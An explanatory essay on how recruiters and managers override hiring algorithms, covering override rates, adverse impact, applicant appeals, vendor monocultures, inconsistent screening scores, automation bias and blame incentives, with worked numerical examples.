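# Human Overrides of Hiring Algorithms as Internal Appeal and Audit

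## What happens when a manager overrules a hiring algorithm?

A human override of a hiring algorithm is a decision by a recruiter or manager that departs from a screening tool's recommendation about an applicant. Screening tools score, rank, sort or reject applicants before or while people decide. The recommendation may be a score, a rank, a colour band, or advice to advance or reject the applicant. Many employers that use these tools let someone disagree with them and present this as a protection, reasoning that a person can correct a mistake about one applicant and should notice if the tool misjudges a whole group.

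The protection that overrides give applicants depends a good deal on when in the hiring process a manager can overrule the algorithm and which applicants the manager sees.

### From application to offer

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States and described recruitment as five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. Screening tools are used mostly in the middle of this process, but software now plays some part in all five stages.

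In job design, a hiring manager decides what the post requires. Someone also configures the tool by choosing which skills count and what score is good enough. Several of the recruiters' employers used generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text) to draft the qualifications and, later, the rubric for judging interviews. A manager who rewrites a requirement that the software drafted may change who gets through. But there is no recommendation about a particular person yet, so the change does not count as an override and will not appear in any record of overrides.

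In *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, describes what usually happens after someone applies for a job. The employer's system searches the application for certain words, skills or qualifications, and may then score, rank or filter it. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. An applicant who scores below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter has looked at the application.

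Some employers ask yes-or-no "kill questions" before any scoring, such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the country. The ICO regards these questions as a fixed rule rather than a decision about the person, according to *Key findings*, its account of what British employers told it. A recruiter could depart from the rule only by reopening an applicant's file, for example if the applicant had ticked the wrong box. The scoring that follows involves far more judgement. Employers told the ICO that they used tools to score CVs, written answers, behaviour games, psychometric tests and interview transcripts. Some tools predict personality from an applicant's language and tone of speech in a video interview.

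For overrides, how the score is used matters more than how the tool calculated it. With a cutoff, the tool rejects everyone who falls below it. With a ranked list, nobody is formally rejected, and the recruiter reads from the top for as long as time allows. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) separate filtering from ranking on similar grounds, as different decisions with different consequences. A recruiter can depart from a ranking by scrolling down, but departing from a filter requires permission to open the rejected applications and a reason to do so.

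In practice, a large number of applications makes ranking candidates more like rejecting them. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, so those ranked lowest may go unread, just as rejected applications would.

Most people who speak of a human in the loop are thinking of recruiter review, where a recruiter sees an application with its score and can advance or reject it against the tool's recommendation. An interviewer can also overrule the tool, and is better informed after meeting the applicant. At the offer stage, the hiring manager can choose the candidate the tool ranked fourth over the one it ranked first. The last chance to overrule the tool comes after a rejection, if the applicant objects and someone in the organisation agrees to look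 again.

### A thousand applicants

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants for a group of similar posts. Its screening tool passes 300 and rejects 700. A manager sees only the 300 and overrules the tool by rejecting 30, so 270 go on to the next stage.

All 30 are downward overrides, in which the manager rejected people the tool had scored high. In an upward override, a manager advances or hires someone the tool scored low. This manager cannot make upward overrides because she never sees the 700 people who might benefit from one.

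The override rate is the share of human-reviewed recommendations that the reviewer does not follow. Here it is 30 out of 300, or 10%. Dividing by all 1,000 applicants would give 3%, but that includes 700 recommendations that nobody had a chance to dispute. The employer could truthfully announce that a manager had reviewed every candidate who went forward and had disagreed with the software 10% of the time, without mentioning that nobody reviewed the other 70% of the decisions.

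Counting overrides works slightly differently for ranked lists, since a list with no cutoff contains no explicit advice to reject anyone. The natural test is whether the manager hired a lower-ranked person over a higher-ranked one who was available. If the number of places is fixed, every upward override of this kind comes with a downward one, because the lower-ranked person takes a place that would have gone to someone ranked higher.

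The manager may have a legitimate reason to disagree if she has private information, meaning relevant facts that the tool lacks, such as what an applicant said in an interview. For example, one of the 30 may have told her that he could not work nights, and the job is a night shift. But she may also have rejected him because she disliked his accent, and the record would show the same downward override in either case.

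A common way to look for unfairness between groups is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Say that 500 of the 1,000 applicants are men and 500 are women, and that the tool passes 170 men and 130 women. The selection rates are 34% and 26%, which gives women a ratio of about 0.76. What the manager does next can move this figure a long way:

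| The manager's 30 rejections | Men remaining | Women remaining | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 men, 13 women | 153 | 117 | 0.76 |
| 25 men, 5 women | 145 | 125 | 0.86 |
| 5 men, 25 women | 165 | 105 | 0.64 |

The override rate is 10% in every row. The second and third rows show selective override, in which a person overrules the tool more readily for some groups than for others. Selective override can shrink or widen a gap that the tool created, and the ratio alone does not show whether any one of the 30 deserved rejection.

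In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 has long been a warning sign under the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines of 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has now approved a final rule rescinding those guidelines, as the HR association SHRM reported in *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The vote was 2–1 on 8 December 2026, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers remain liable for disparate impact, which means practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. The ratio is therefore still useful for describing a gap, even though the agency is dropping the 0.8 threshold from its own guidance.

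### How often does a person look?

The most useful recent survey is the 2026 Hiring Insights Report, for which Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé-writing tools, polled 1,000 US hiring managers. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) gives the results. Of those polled, 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% said they used it to screen or rank applications. As for control, 32% said AI recommends or ranks candidates but humans make all final hiring decisions. Another 22% said AI was confined to administrative support, and only 6% said it could advance or reject people with limited human review.

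A further 19% said that AI screens out some candidates using rules set by humans, but the people who set those rules in advance have not reviewed the individual applicants the rules reject.

The results of a second survey from the same year were much bleaker. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 65% of employers said that AI automatically rejects candidates before any human review. 11% said it rejected between 51% and 75% of applicants, the range that includes the 1,000-applicant example, and another 3% said it rejected more than 75%. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, 47% of the respondents also said they might have missed candidates this way.

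Part of the conflict probably comes from wording. A manager at the employer with 1,000 applicants could truthfully tell one pollster that humans make all final hiring decisions, and tell another that software rejects people before anyone reads their applications. Other figures are harder to reconcile. Kyra Wilson, a researcher at the University of Washington, has cited a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. But in a survey of nearly 1,400 workers that HR Dive reported, 35% of the companies using AI rejected candidates on its recommendation at any stage, and another 39% did so only in the early stages. A person may have confirmed some of those rejections, but we can't tell from the answers how many.

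Even the extent of AI use is uncertain. SHRM's *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026) reports that 46% of organisations expected to use AI in human resources that year, well below the 79% in the Resume Genius poll. SHRM's research drew on more than 1,900 HR professionals, according to *The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026).

The ICO's evidence is probably better on this point, because the regulator examined how employers' processes worked instead of relying on a ticked box. It spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many of those using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement. Some believed their tools only supported decisions when the tools may have been making them. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical, though volunteers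 are probably more careful than most.

The regulator saw the most tension between efficiency and human involvement where employers were rejecting people. In *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, it treats a tool as mere decision support only if a human decides whether each candidate progresses. The manager with 300 files meets that standard for those 300 applicants but not for the other 700. So human review seems to be common for applicants who advance, but is much less certain for those who don't.

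### Correction, detection and blame

People expect overrides to serve three different purposes. The first is to correct a single decision, as in an internal appeal, where someone with the power to change a decision reconsiders it within the organisation that made it. The second is to reveal faults in the tool, which is part of the purpose of an audit, a systematic check of how the tool performs across many decisions. The third is to make a named person responsible for the decision, so that an applicant, a court or a chief executive can find out who made it.

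A process can do any of these without doing the others. Suppose one of the 700 rejected applicants complains. A recruiter reads her file, sees that the tool failed to recognise a foreign qualification, and moves her to interview. Her appeal has succeeded, but if the recruiter tells nobody, the review fails as an audit because the tool will keep rejecting everyone else with that qualification.

In the reverse case, the employer fills the posts, then draws 50 of the 700 rejected files at random, finds the same fault, and repairs the tool. The audit helps future applicants, but the people whose files revealed the fault still don't get a job.

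The ICO found something close to the first pattern when it spoke with employers. Many had standard procedures for contesting a recruitment decision and bringing in a human, but only a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias.

The manager's 30 overrides also make a poor audit because the employer will eventually learn how the people it hires perform, but not how the 30 people the manager turned away or the 700 the tool rejected would have performed. This is the selective outcomes problem, in which mistaken rejections go unseen because results exist only for the people who were selected.

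Responsibility is the easiest of the three to arrange because it takes only a signature. Suppose the manager clears all 300 files in a four-hour afternoon, which gives her 48 seconds for each. Her name is on every decision, but she could hardly have examined the grounds for any of them. The ICO asks in *Meaningful human involvement* whether a person can really influence a decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A signature doesn't prove any of these things. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed believed they had final authority, but generative AI was shaping the job criteria and interview summaries they relied on. Aylin Caliskan, a computer scientist who worked with Wilson on how people respond to biased hiring recommendations, accepts that users have agency but told the University of Washington, "I don't want to place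 all the responsibility on people using AI."

### Knowledge or error

Whether overrides improve hiring is an empirical question. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), a study of job testing at 15 firms, gives reasons to expect either result. An employer that gives more weight to test scores may reduce the influence of human bias and mistakes, but it may also lose valuable private information that its managers hold.

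Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who appeared to hire against a test's recommendations had worse hires on average. This is the first serious evidence against the hopeful view that managers overrule a hiring tool because meeting the applicants and knowing the team and the work gives them information the tool could not have. If that view is right, people hired against the tool's advice should do at least as well as those hired on it, and managers who use their discretion more should not end up with worse staff.

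The pessimistic view contains two opposing complaints. One is that managers overrule the tool too freely, out of error or prejudice. The other is that they hardly overrule it at all because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Managers would then have the power to override on paper while the tool in effect decided. In an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people largely copied biased recommendations about whom to interview.

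An employer worried about prejudice will want to restrict its managers' discretion, while one worried about automation bias will want them to use it more. Both problems can occur together, since a manager may accept most of the tool's recommendations with little scrutiny and still be unfair in the few cases where she intervenes. The 30 rejections behind a 10% override rate might reflect the manager's knowledge, her prejudice, or a glance at each file that caught only a few obvious misfits. To find out which, researchers need to know what happened to the applicants, or to run an experiment in which they already know which recommendations are wrong.

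## Is a manager's override an appeal for the applicant?

A manager's override, like a successful appeal, can put a rejected applicant back in the running. But an appeal starts when the applicant asks someone to review the decision, while an override depends on the manager thinking of it. The applicant may never learn that an override happened or was possible.

### What an appeal needs

Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes in Great Britain, sets out what an appeal at work usually involves in its *Code of Practice on discipline and grievance procedures* (2015). The code covers employees, so an employer doesn't breach it by rejecting a job applicant without a hearing, but it is still a useful standard. An employee who thinks a disciplinary decision was wrong starts the appeal and gives the grounds in writing. In a dismissal, the employer should already have given its reasons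 and mentioned the right of appeal. Wherever possible, a manager not previously involved in the case hears the appeal, and the employer then reports the result in writing.

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) uses Australian administrative law, which covers appeals against government decisions, to work out what people need to challenge an algorithm's decision. Their needs include notice of how to seek a review, a statement of reasons, and a reviewer who can provide a remedy. The paper also distinguishes judicial review, where a court considers only whether the process was lawful, from merits review. A merits reviewer considers whether the decision was right and can make a new one, which is what a rejected applicant who still wants the interview is looking for.

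An appeal needs someone who can start it, a stated ground, access to the reasons, a fresh look by a person with authority, and a reported result. The manager in the earlier example, who saw 300 of 1,000 applicants and rejected 30 of them, provides very little of this. Only she can start an override. She may have a ground, such as the applicant's being unable to work nights, but it is hers rather than the applicant's, and she may not write it down. The applicant's rejection email would probably read the same whether the software or the manager made the decision.

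An applicant who isn't given reasons for a decision has little to argue with. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of a comment on draft rules in Colorado. An applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to check. If the employer says it found four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can look for a missing job or question how the employer counted the months.

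A manager's override is most like an appeal in that she can change the result. But she isn't taking a very fresh look at the file if she sees the score first. She also acts for the employer, and her task is to fill the posts. If she already has enough good candidates, she has no particular reason to override another applicant's rejection, however badly the tool misjudged him. An internal appeal reviewer also works for the employer, but has to answer the applicant's argument.

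All 30 overrides in the example were downward, so the people affected might want to appeal against the override itself. Some of the submissions that *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed would allow this by letting people challenge a human decision maker's role as well as the algorithm.

Applicants seldom seem to have another way to get a human to review a decision. Many of the British employers that spoke to the ICO had general procedures for disputing decisions, but the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* reports no widespread evidence that candidates could obtain human review. One employer told candidates by email that they had a right to human intervention, but it had no method for handling requests. Another had an online form for requests, but linked to it from a privacy notice that it never directed candidates to during recruitment.

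### The applicants nobody sees

A manager can only rescue applicants whose files she opens, so even perfect judgement would not help the 700 in the example. Better training or more discretion would do nothing about this visibility problem.

Giving a manager access to the files may not be enough either. The ICO describes an employer whose tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager could read every candidate's answers and had been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrated on the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator counts her rejections of the red candidates as solely automated decisions.

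A rejected applicant who applies somewhere else may be screened by software from the same vendor. Applying elsewhere is the usual advice, and it is reasonable if the next employer will judge the application independently.

### One vendor, many employers

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, tested what happens in that case. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The researchers obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with short online games meant to measure traits such as risk taking and processing speed. The data cover 4,197,168 applications submitted by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

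For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5.

The average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for people to read, so the researchers treated "do not recommend" as a rejection. This is plausible, but they had no data on what hiring managers did with the recommendations. They cite earlier work in which recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time. Some pymetrics clients may have made upward overrides that are missing from the data.

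The racial disparities were easy to miss. Across all positions together, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest of these gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.90, comfortably above the 0.8 warning line. But people apply for particular jobs, and the researchers found a different picture when they took each position separately:

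| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions showing adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications going to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Number of those applications | 39,986 | 115,317 |
| Extra recommendations if rates had matched the most selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

A position counted only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions at once. Bommasani and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the problem, because only about 40% of applicants had reported their race and they left out positions with fewer than 30 such applicants. Their figures show that a vendor can look fine on pooled data while many of its clients' positions would attract scrutiny, but don't prove that any employer broke the law.

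The second finding is that 10% of people who applied to four positions received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had rejected 41.8% of its applicants independently, only about 3% of people who applied to four would have been rejected by all of them (0.418⁴). This comparison is rough because some positions reject far more people than others. But repeated rejection was also more common, at every number of applications, than under the researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate.

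One reason is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so a second employer's model often scored the same performance. In 42 cases, different employers shared a model. The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently.

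To test whether applying more widely would have helped, the researchers sampled 1,000 applicants and ran 939 of them through 495 pymetrics models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to models that shared applicants with those the person had actually faced, an average of 145 models. An applicant had to face 25 models drawn at random from these to bring the chance of rejection by all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

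After those 25 applications, an applicant is almost certain to have reached the pool that humans consider at one employer or more, but getting an interview may take many more applications. In principle, a manager at any of the 25 employers could provide the independent judgement that the software doesn't by reviewing applicants it did not recommend. If all the managers look only at recommended applicants, the repeated rejections stand.

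Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so some of the people every model rejected may have been poor candidates for those jobs. Game-based tests may also behave differently from tools that score CVs.

### Can a manager tell that a score is wrong?

Even when a manager opens the file, she may find the score hard to judge. Privacy International, a London campaign group, tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026 and published the results that July. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), the group posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members then applied repeatedly with the same CVs.

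Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* reports that Talenteria scored the same legal officer CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the same technologist CV from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of ten identical technologist applications a 28% match, but it gave a technologist CV written by ChatGPT 55% on one submission and 78% on another. Both platforms scored the ChatGPT CVs higher than the staff members' own, although one ChatGPT CV had a placeholder instead of a degree.

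Suppose the employer sets the cutoff at 6, as Privacy International did in a later test. A manager who wants to interview the legal officer would be making an upward override if the score came out at 5.5 and agreeing with the tool if it came out at 7.23, even though neither the applicant nor the manager's judgement had changed. If the manager sees only applicants who pass, she may never meet the legal officer, and she can't tell from the one score on her screen that another run might have produced a different result.

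The written explanations were not much help. One Talenteria summary listed a candidate as having less than three years of relevant experience and lacking depth in human rights work, yet the score beside it was 7 out of 10. A manager could check those statements against the CV, but neither platform showed how it converted such statements into a score.

A manager who doesn't understand an applicant's score could still put it aside, read the CV and decide for herself. That would be a merits review, but it would take time that the employer bought the tool to save.

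Both platforms also presented the algorithm's assessment as the default. When Privacy International tested them, recruiters couldn't edit a score. On Talenteria, they could move a low-scoring applicant into the accepted folder, but the score stayed on the record, and Privacy International worried that a second recruiter might think the acceptance was a mistake. Talenteria (2026) replied that recruiters can now replace the match score with their own and that it has moved to newer AI models. Manatal did not respond.

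Talenteria also pointed out that qualified people may weigh the same CV differently. The objection is fair because Privacy International had no human recruiters score the CVs for comparison. The tests used free trials and two people's CVs, so they are better evidence that scores can vary than of how often they do. The group found nothing on either company's website about how a candidate could challenge a score, and Talenteria's new override is for recruiters.

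### Three routes to a second look

An employer that wants someone to check the tool's decisions has three main options. It can rely on the manager to override the tool, have her refer doubtful cases to a second person inside the firm, or let applicants ask for a review.

| | Manager's override | Escalation inside the firm | Review at the applicant's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The manager | A manager, a recruiter or an automatic flag | The applicant |
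| Whose case the reviewer hears | The manager's own view | The first reviewer's doubts | The applicant's objection |
| Who decides | The same manager | A second person | Ideally, someone new to the case |
| What the applicant learns | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | The result, with reasons if the process is good |
| Who misses out | Anyone whose file she doesn't open | Anyone nobody refers | Anyone who doesn't ask |

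Escalation fixes one weakness of the override by having someone new review the decision. If software makes the referral, escalation can also reach applicants the manager never sees. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a system that checks each decision for signs that stand-ins for a protected characteristic lowered the score. The system can send a suspect rejection to a person before it becomes final, but the applicant still takes no part.

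Research on contestability, people's ability to challenge decisions about themselves, supports reserving the word "appeal" for the third route. Lyons and colleagues distinguish between letting expert users question a system and giving the people it affects the means to appeal. A manager's override is an example of the former. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) draws on an account of contestability as part of a "procedural relationship between decision-subjects and human controllers". A manager who silently changes a score has no such relationship with the applicant.

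Whether an override counts as an appeal matters in practice because the applicant often knows what went wrong. The main argument for letting managers overrule the tool is that they have private information, much of it from interviews. But an applicant whom the tool rejects at the first stage never gets an interview. If the tool failed to recognise her foreign qualification, she is best placed to point that out, and an override gives her no opportunity to do so.

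An applicant wouldn't need to understand the whole model to start a challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* separates the information needed to trigger a review from the information needed to overturn the decision. "You recorded four months of experience and I have four years" should be enough to trigger a review, and the reviewer can then check the documents. The paper also notes that a human with the final say can make a challenge harder, because the applicant then has to find out how that person used the algorithm's recommendation.

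Telling her to add some keywords and reapply would help her seek recourse, which *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes as treating the decision as correct and trying to change the result. Contesting the decision would instead mean maintaining that it was wrong.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a right to ask for review can fail in practice: people get no reason, get a reason they can't test, have nowhere to take a complaint, face a reviewer with no clear standards, or win and see nothing corrected. In a sample of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, people with at least some access to the evidence won 101 of their 109 finished cases, while those without it won 1 of 11. Stewart attributes much of this gap to which cases reach court, so we can't use it to estimate how many rejected job applicants would win an internal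 review if employers showed them more of the evidence.

A Dutch case about Uber drivers offers a useful warning from outside hiring. Uber argued that humans had reviewed its algorithms' decisions, including dismissals. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that those reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

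In the United States, Uber and Lyft drivers can appeal after losing access to the app, and both companies say that drivers who appeal can deal with people. Yet only about 3.5% of the more than 30,000 drivers removed from ride-hailing platforms in Chicago between January 2019 and July 2026 got back on, according to the Economic Hardship Reporting Project's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026). That figure includes drivers who never appealed and drivers whom the companies were right to remove, so it isn't the success rate of appeals. But ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) reports that several Uber drivers returned after a television station took up their cases, so some decisions could evidently change after someone outside the company asked about them.

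### The case for the informal override

Defenders of overrides can reply that applicants care more about getting the interview than about whether the process counts as an appeal. A manager can change a decision in minutes, while a formal review may succeed only after someone else has the job. According to Acas (2026), resolving workplace problems informally costs a tenth as much as using formal procedures. But that figure comes from disputes with existing staff, and Acas's informal route for workers' concerns still starts with the worker raising the problem.

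The better argument is that an override can help people who would never complain. Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried a decision, though the ICO couldn't say why. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users in which 230 had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had not. Some of the 245 didn't know how to appeal, or expected no answer. Appeals tend to favour people with the knowledge and confidence to make them, but a manager can correct a mistake even if the applicant has neither.

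How much this matters depends on which applications the manager sees. Suppose 35 of the 700 rejected applicants deserved an interview. If one in ten of those 35 asked for a review and the reviewer got every case right, three or four would get an interview. The manager, who sees none of the 700, would help none of them. If the employer also gave her the 100 rejected applications closest to the cutoff, and 15 of the 35 were among them, she could get interviews for up to 15 people, though the other 20 would still need a way to request a review.

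## Why do people follow the recommendation, and why do they reject it?

Suppose the employer gives its manager the 100 rejected applications closest to the cutoff. Whether the 15 strong candidates among them get an interview then depends on how she treats their failing scores. She may go along with a score because it influences how she reads the application, because checking it takes effort, or because she would have to answer for a bad hire. She may reject it because she has seen the tool fail, or because she trusts her own judgement of people more.

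### A score seen first

Automation bias is an old problem in fields such as aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who rely on automated systems both overlook problems that the system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. A recruiter might fail to notice that a high scorer lacks a required licence, or turn down a qualified applicant because the score is low. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that psychologists mostly treat the bias as misplaced attention. The suspected causes include tiredness, workload, poor training, screen design and how accountable the person is for the result.

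Anchoring is a more specific effect, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they saw beforehand. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw the anchor before the background information and others saw it afterwards. On average, those who saw it first moved 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value, and those who saw it later moved 68% of the way. With an anchor of 40 and a true value of 80, their estimates would be about 60 and 67.

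A manager who sees a score before she opens the CV is in a worse position than one who reads the CV first. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) cite two studies of algorithmic advice in which people followed a recommendation more closely if they saw it at the start than if they had already made a provisional judgement.

An early recommendation may also change what a recruiter looks for. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters see a list of 100 AI-recommended candidates before they search a CV database themselves, and they can ignore the list. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found that recruiters who looked at the list before searching contacted a more gender-balanced group from their own searches than recruiters who skipped it, even though the list itself under-represented women. But recruiters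 chose when to use the list, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result.

We know less about how strongly these effects apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task that matched their real work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts gave slightly more weight to their own first estimate than to the AI's, but their final answers still moved toward the AI's, and moved further under time pressure.

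People also follow wrong advice from language models. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested people's reasoning with an optional AI assistant that sometimes gave wrong answers. In the first of their three studies, people who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Participants answered about 46% of questions correctly without help, 71% when the assistant was right and 31% when it was wrong. Using the assistant also raised their confidence, even after errors.

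Advice can also discourage people from admitting doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. A manager who would otherwise have asked a colleague about a borderline applicant might decide alone because the tool has supplied an answer.

### Effort and the quality of the tool

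A reviewer may also follow the tool because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models this as a choice between accepting the advice without effort and making an effort that always reveals the right answer. The recruiter checks only if the risk of error from following the tool outweighs the effort of checking.

In a simplified version, suppose she minds the effort of checking a file as much as a 20% chance of getting it wrong. If the tool is right 75% of the time, following it carries a 25% risk of error, so she checks every file and gets them all right. If the tool is right 85% of the time, the risk is only 15%, so she checks nothing and gets 15% of the files wrong, a worse result than with the less accurate tool.

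To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, and the recruiters had to choose on that ability alone, so Dell'Acqua knew the right decision for every applicant. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They clicked to open parts of each application, and the platform recorded their clicks and time.

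Some recruiters had no AI. The others worked, by random assignment, with a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and their instructions told them how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. The main results cover the next 32, without feedback, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check:

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Perfect |
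|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker of the two imperfect tools spent about 50% longer on each application, a statistically clear difference, but didn't click significantly more. Accuracy differed by one percentage point between the two groups, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker tool scored higher on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with their confidence in it, but that result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The experiment is therefore good evidence that a better tool can make reviewers spend less time, but weak evidence that it makes their decisions worse.

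"Falling asleep" is also an odd description of what the recruiters did. Those with the 85% tool could have been right 85% of the time by always following it, but they overruled it in about a quarter of cases and were right 74% of the time. They seem to have paid too little attention to improve on the tool, yet still disagreed with it often. The model doesn't account for this because it assumes that effort always reveals the truth, whereas recruiters working without AI were wrong about more than a quarter of applicants.

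Even a little extra effort can affect whether people override a recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so required extra effort. An employer creates the same kind of obstacle when it lets a manager accept a score with one click but asks for a written reason to override it, although the reason may be useful for other purposes.

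### Who gets the blame

Even a manager who has read the file and disagrees with the tool may follow it to protect herself. McLaughlin and Spiess describe this with a principal–agent model, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ slightly from its own. Applied to hiring, it works like this:

1. The employer chooses how the tool turns an applicant's data into advice to hire or reject.
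2. The manager sees the advice, along with private information of her own.
3. She decides, and the applicant turns out to be good or poor.
4. A mistake costs the employer and the manager the same, except that the manager suffers an extra penalty if she made it against the tool's advice.

Suppose that rejecting a good applicant is a loss of 4 and hiring a poor one is a loss of 6, in any unit the employer chooses. If the manager overrode the tool to make a poor hire, she also takes blame equivalent to a further loss of 10. She has interviewed an applicant and, after considering the tool's advice, thinks there is a 30% chance that he will be a poor hire.

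| | Expected cost of hiring | Expected cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| For the employer | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |
| For the manager, if the tool said hire | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |
| For the manager, if the tool said reject | 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |

The employer would want the decision-maker to hire the candidate whatever the tool recommended. But she will hire him only if the tool recommends him, even though her opinion of him is the same either way.

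More generally, let *r* be the loss from rejecting a good applicant, *h* the loss from hiring a poor one, and *b* the extra blame for hiring a poor one against advice. Without the extra blame, the manager hires anyone whose chance of being poor is at most *r*/(*r* + *h*), which is 40% here. When the advice is to reject, the limit drops to *r*/(*r* + *h* + *b*), or 20%. She then rejects applicants whose chance of being poor is between 20% and 40%, even though the employer would want to hire them.

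McLaughlin and Spiess prove that increasing the penalty never makes the manager less likely to follow the advice. A larger penalty also tends to raise the employer's losses, because the manager's private information goes unused. In some settings, the employer would do better to give her no recommendation.

The penalty can come from the manager's own aversion to losses rather than from a boss. People often feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and a manager may measure both against the tool's advice. If losses count double for her, the effect in this example is the same as a blame penalty of 6, which would lower the limit to 25%, and she would still reject the applicant.

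In real hiring, downward overrides are probably fairly safe for the manager, while upward overrides risk blame. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that if a manager hires someone against the tool's advice and he performs badly, everyone can see it. If she rejects someone the tool recommended, nobody finds out how good that person would have been. Managers may therefore be reluctant to make the upward overrides that the 15 strong candidates just below the cutoff need.

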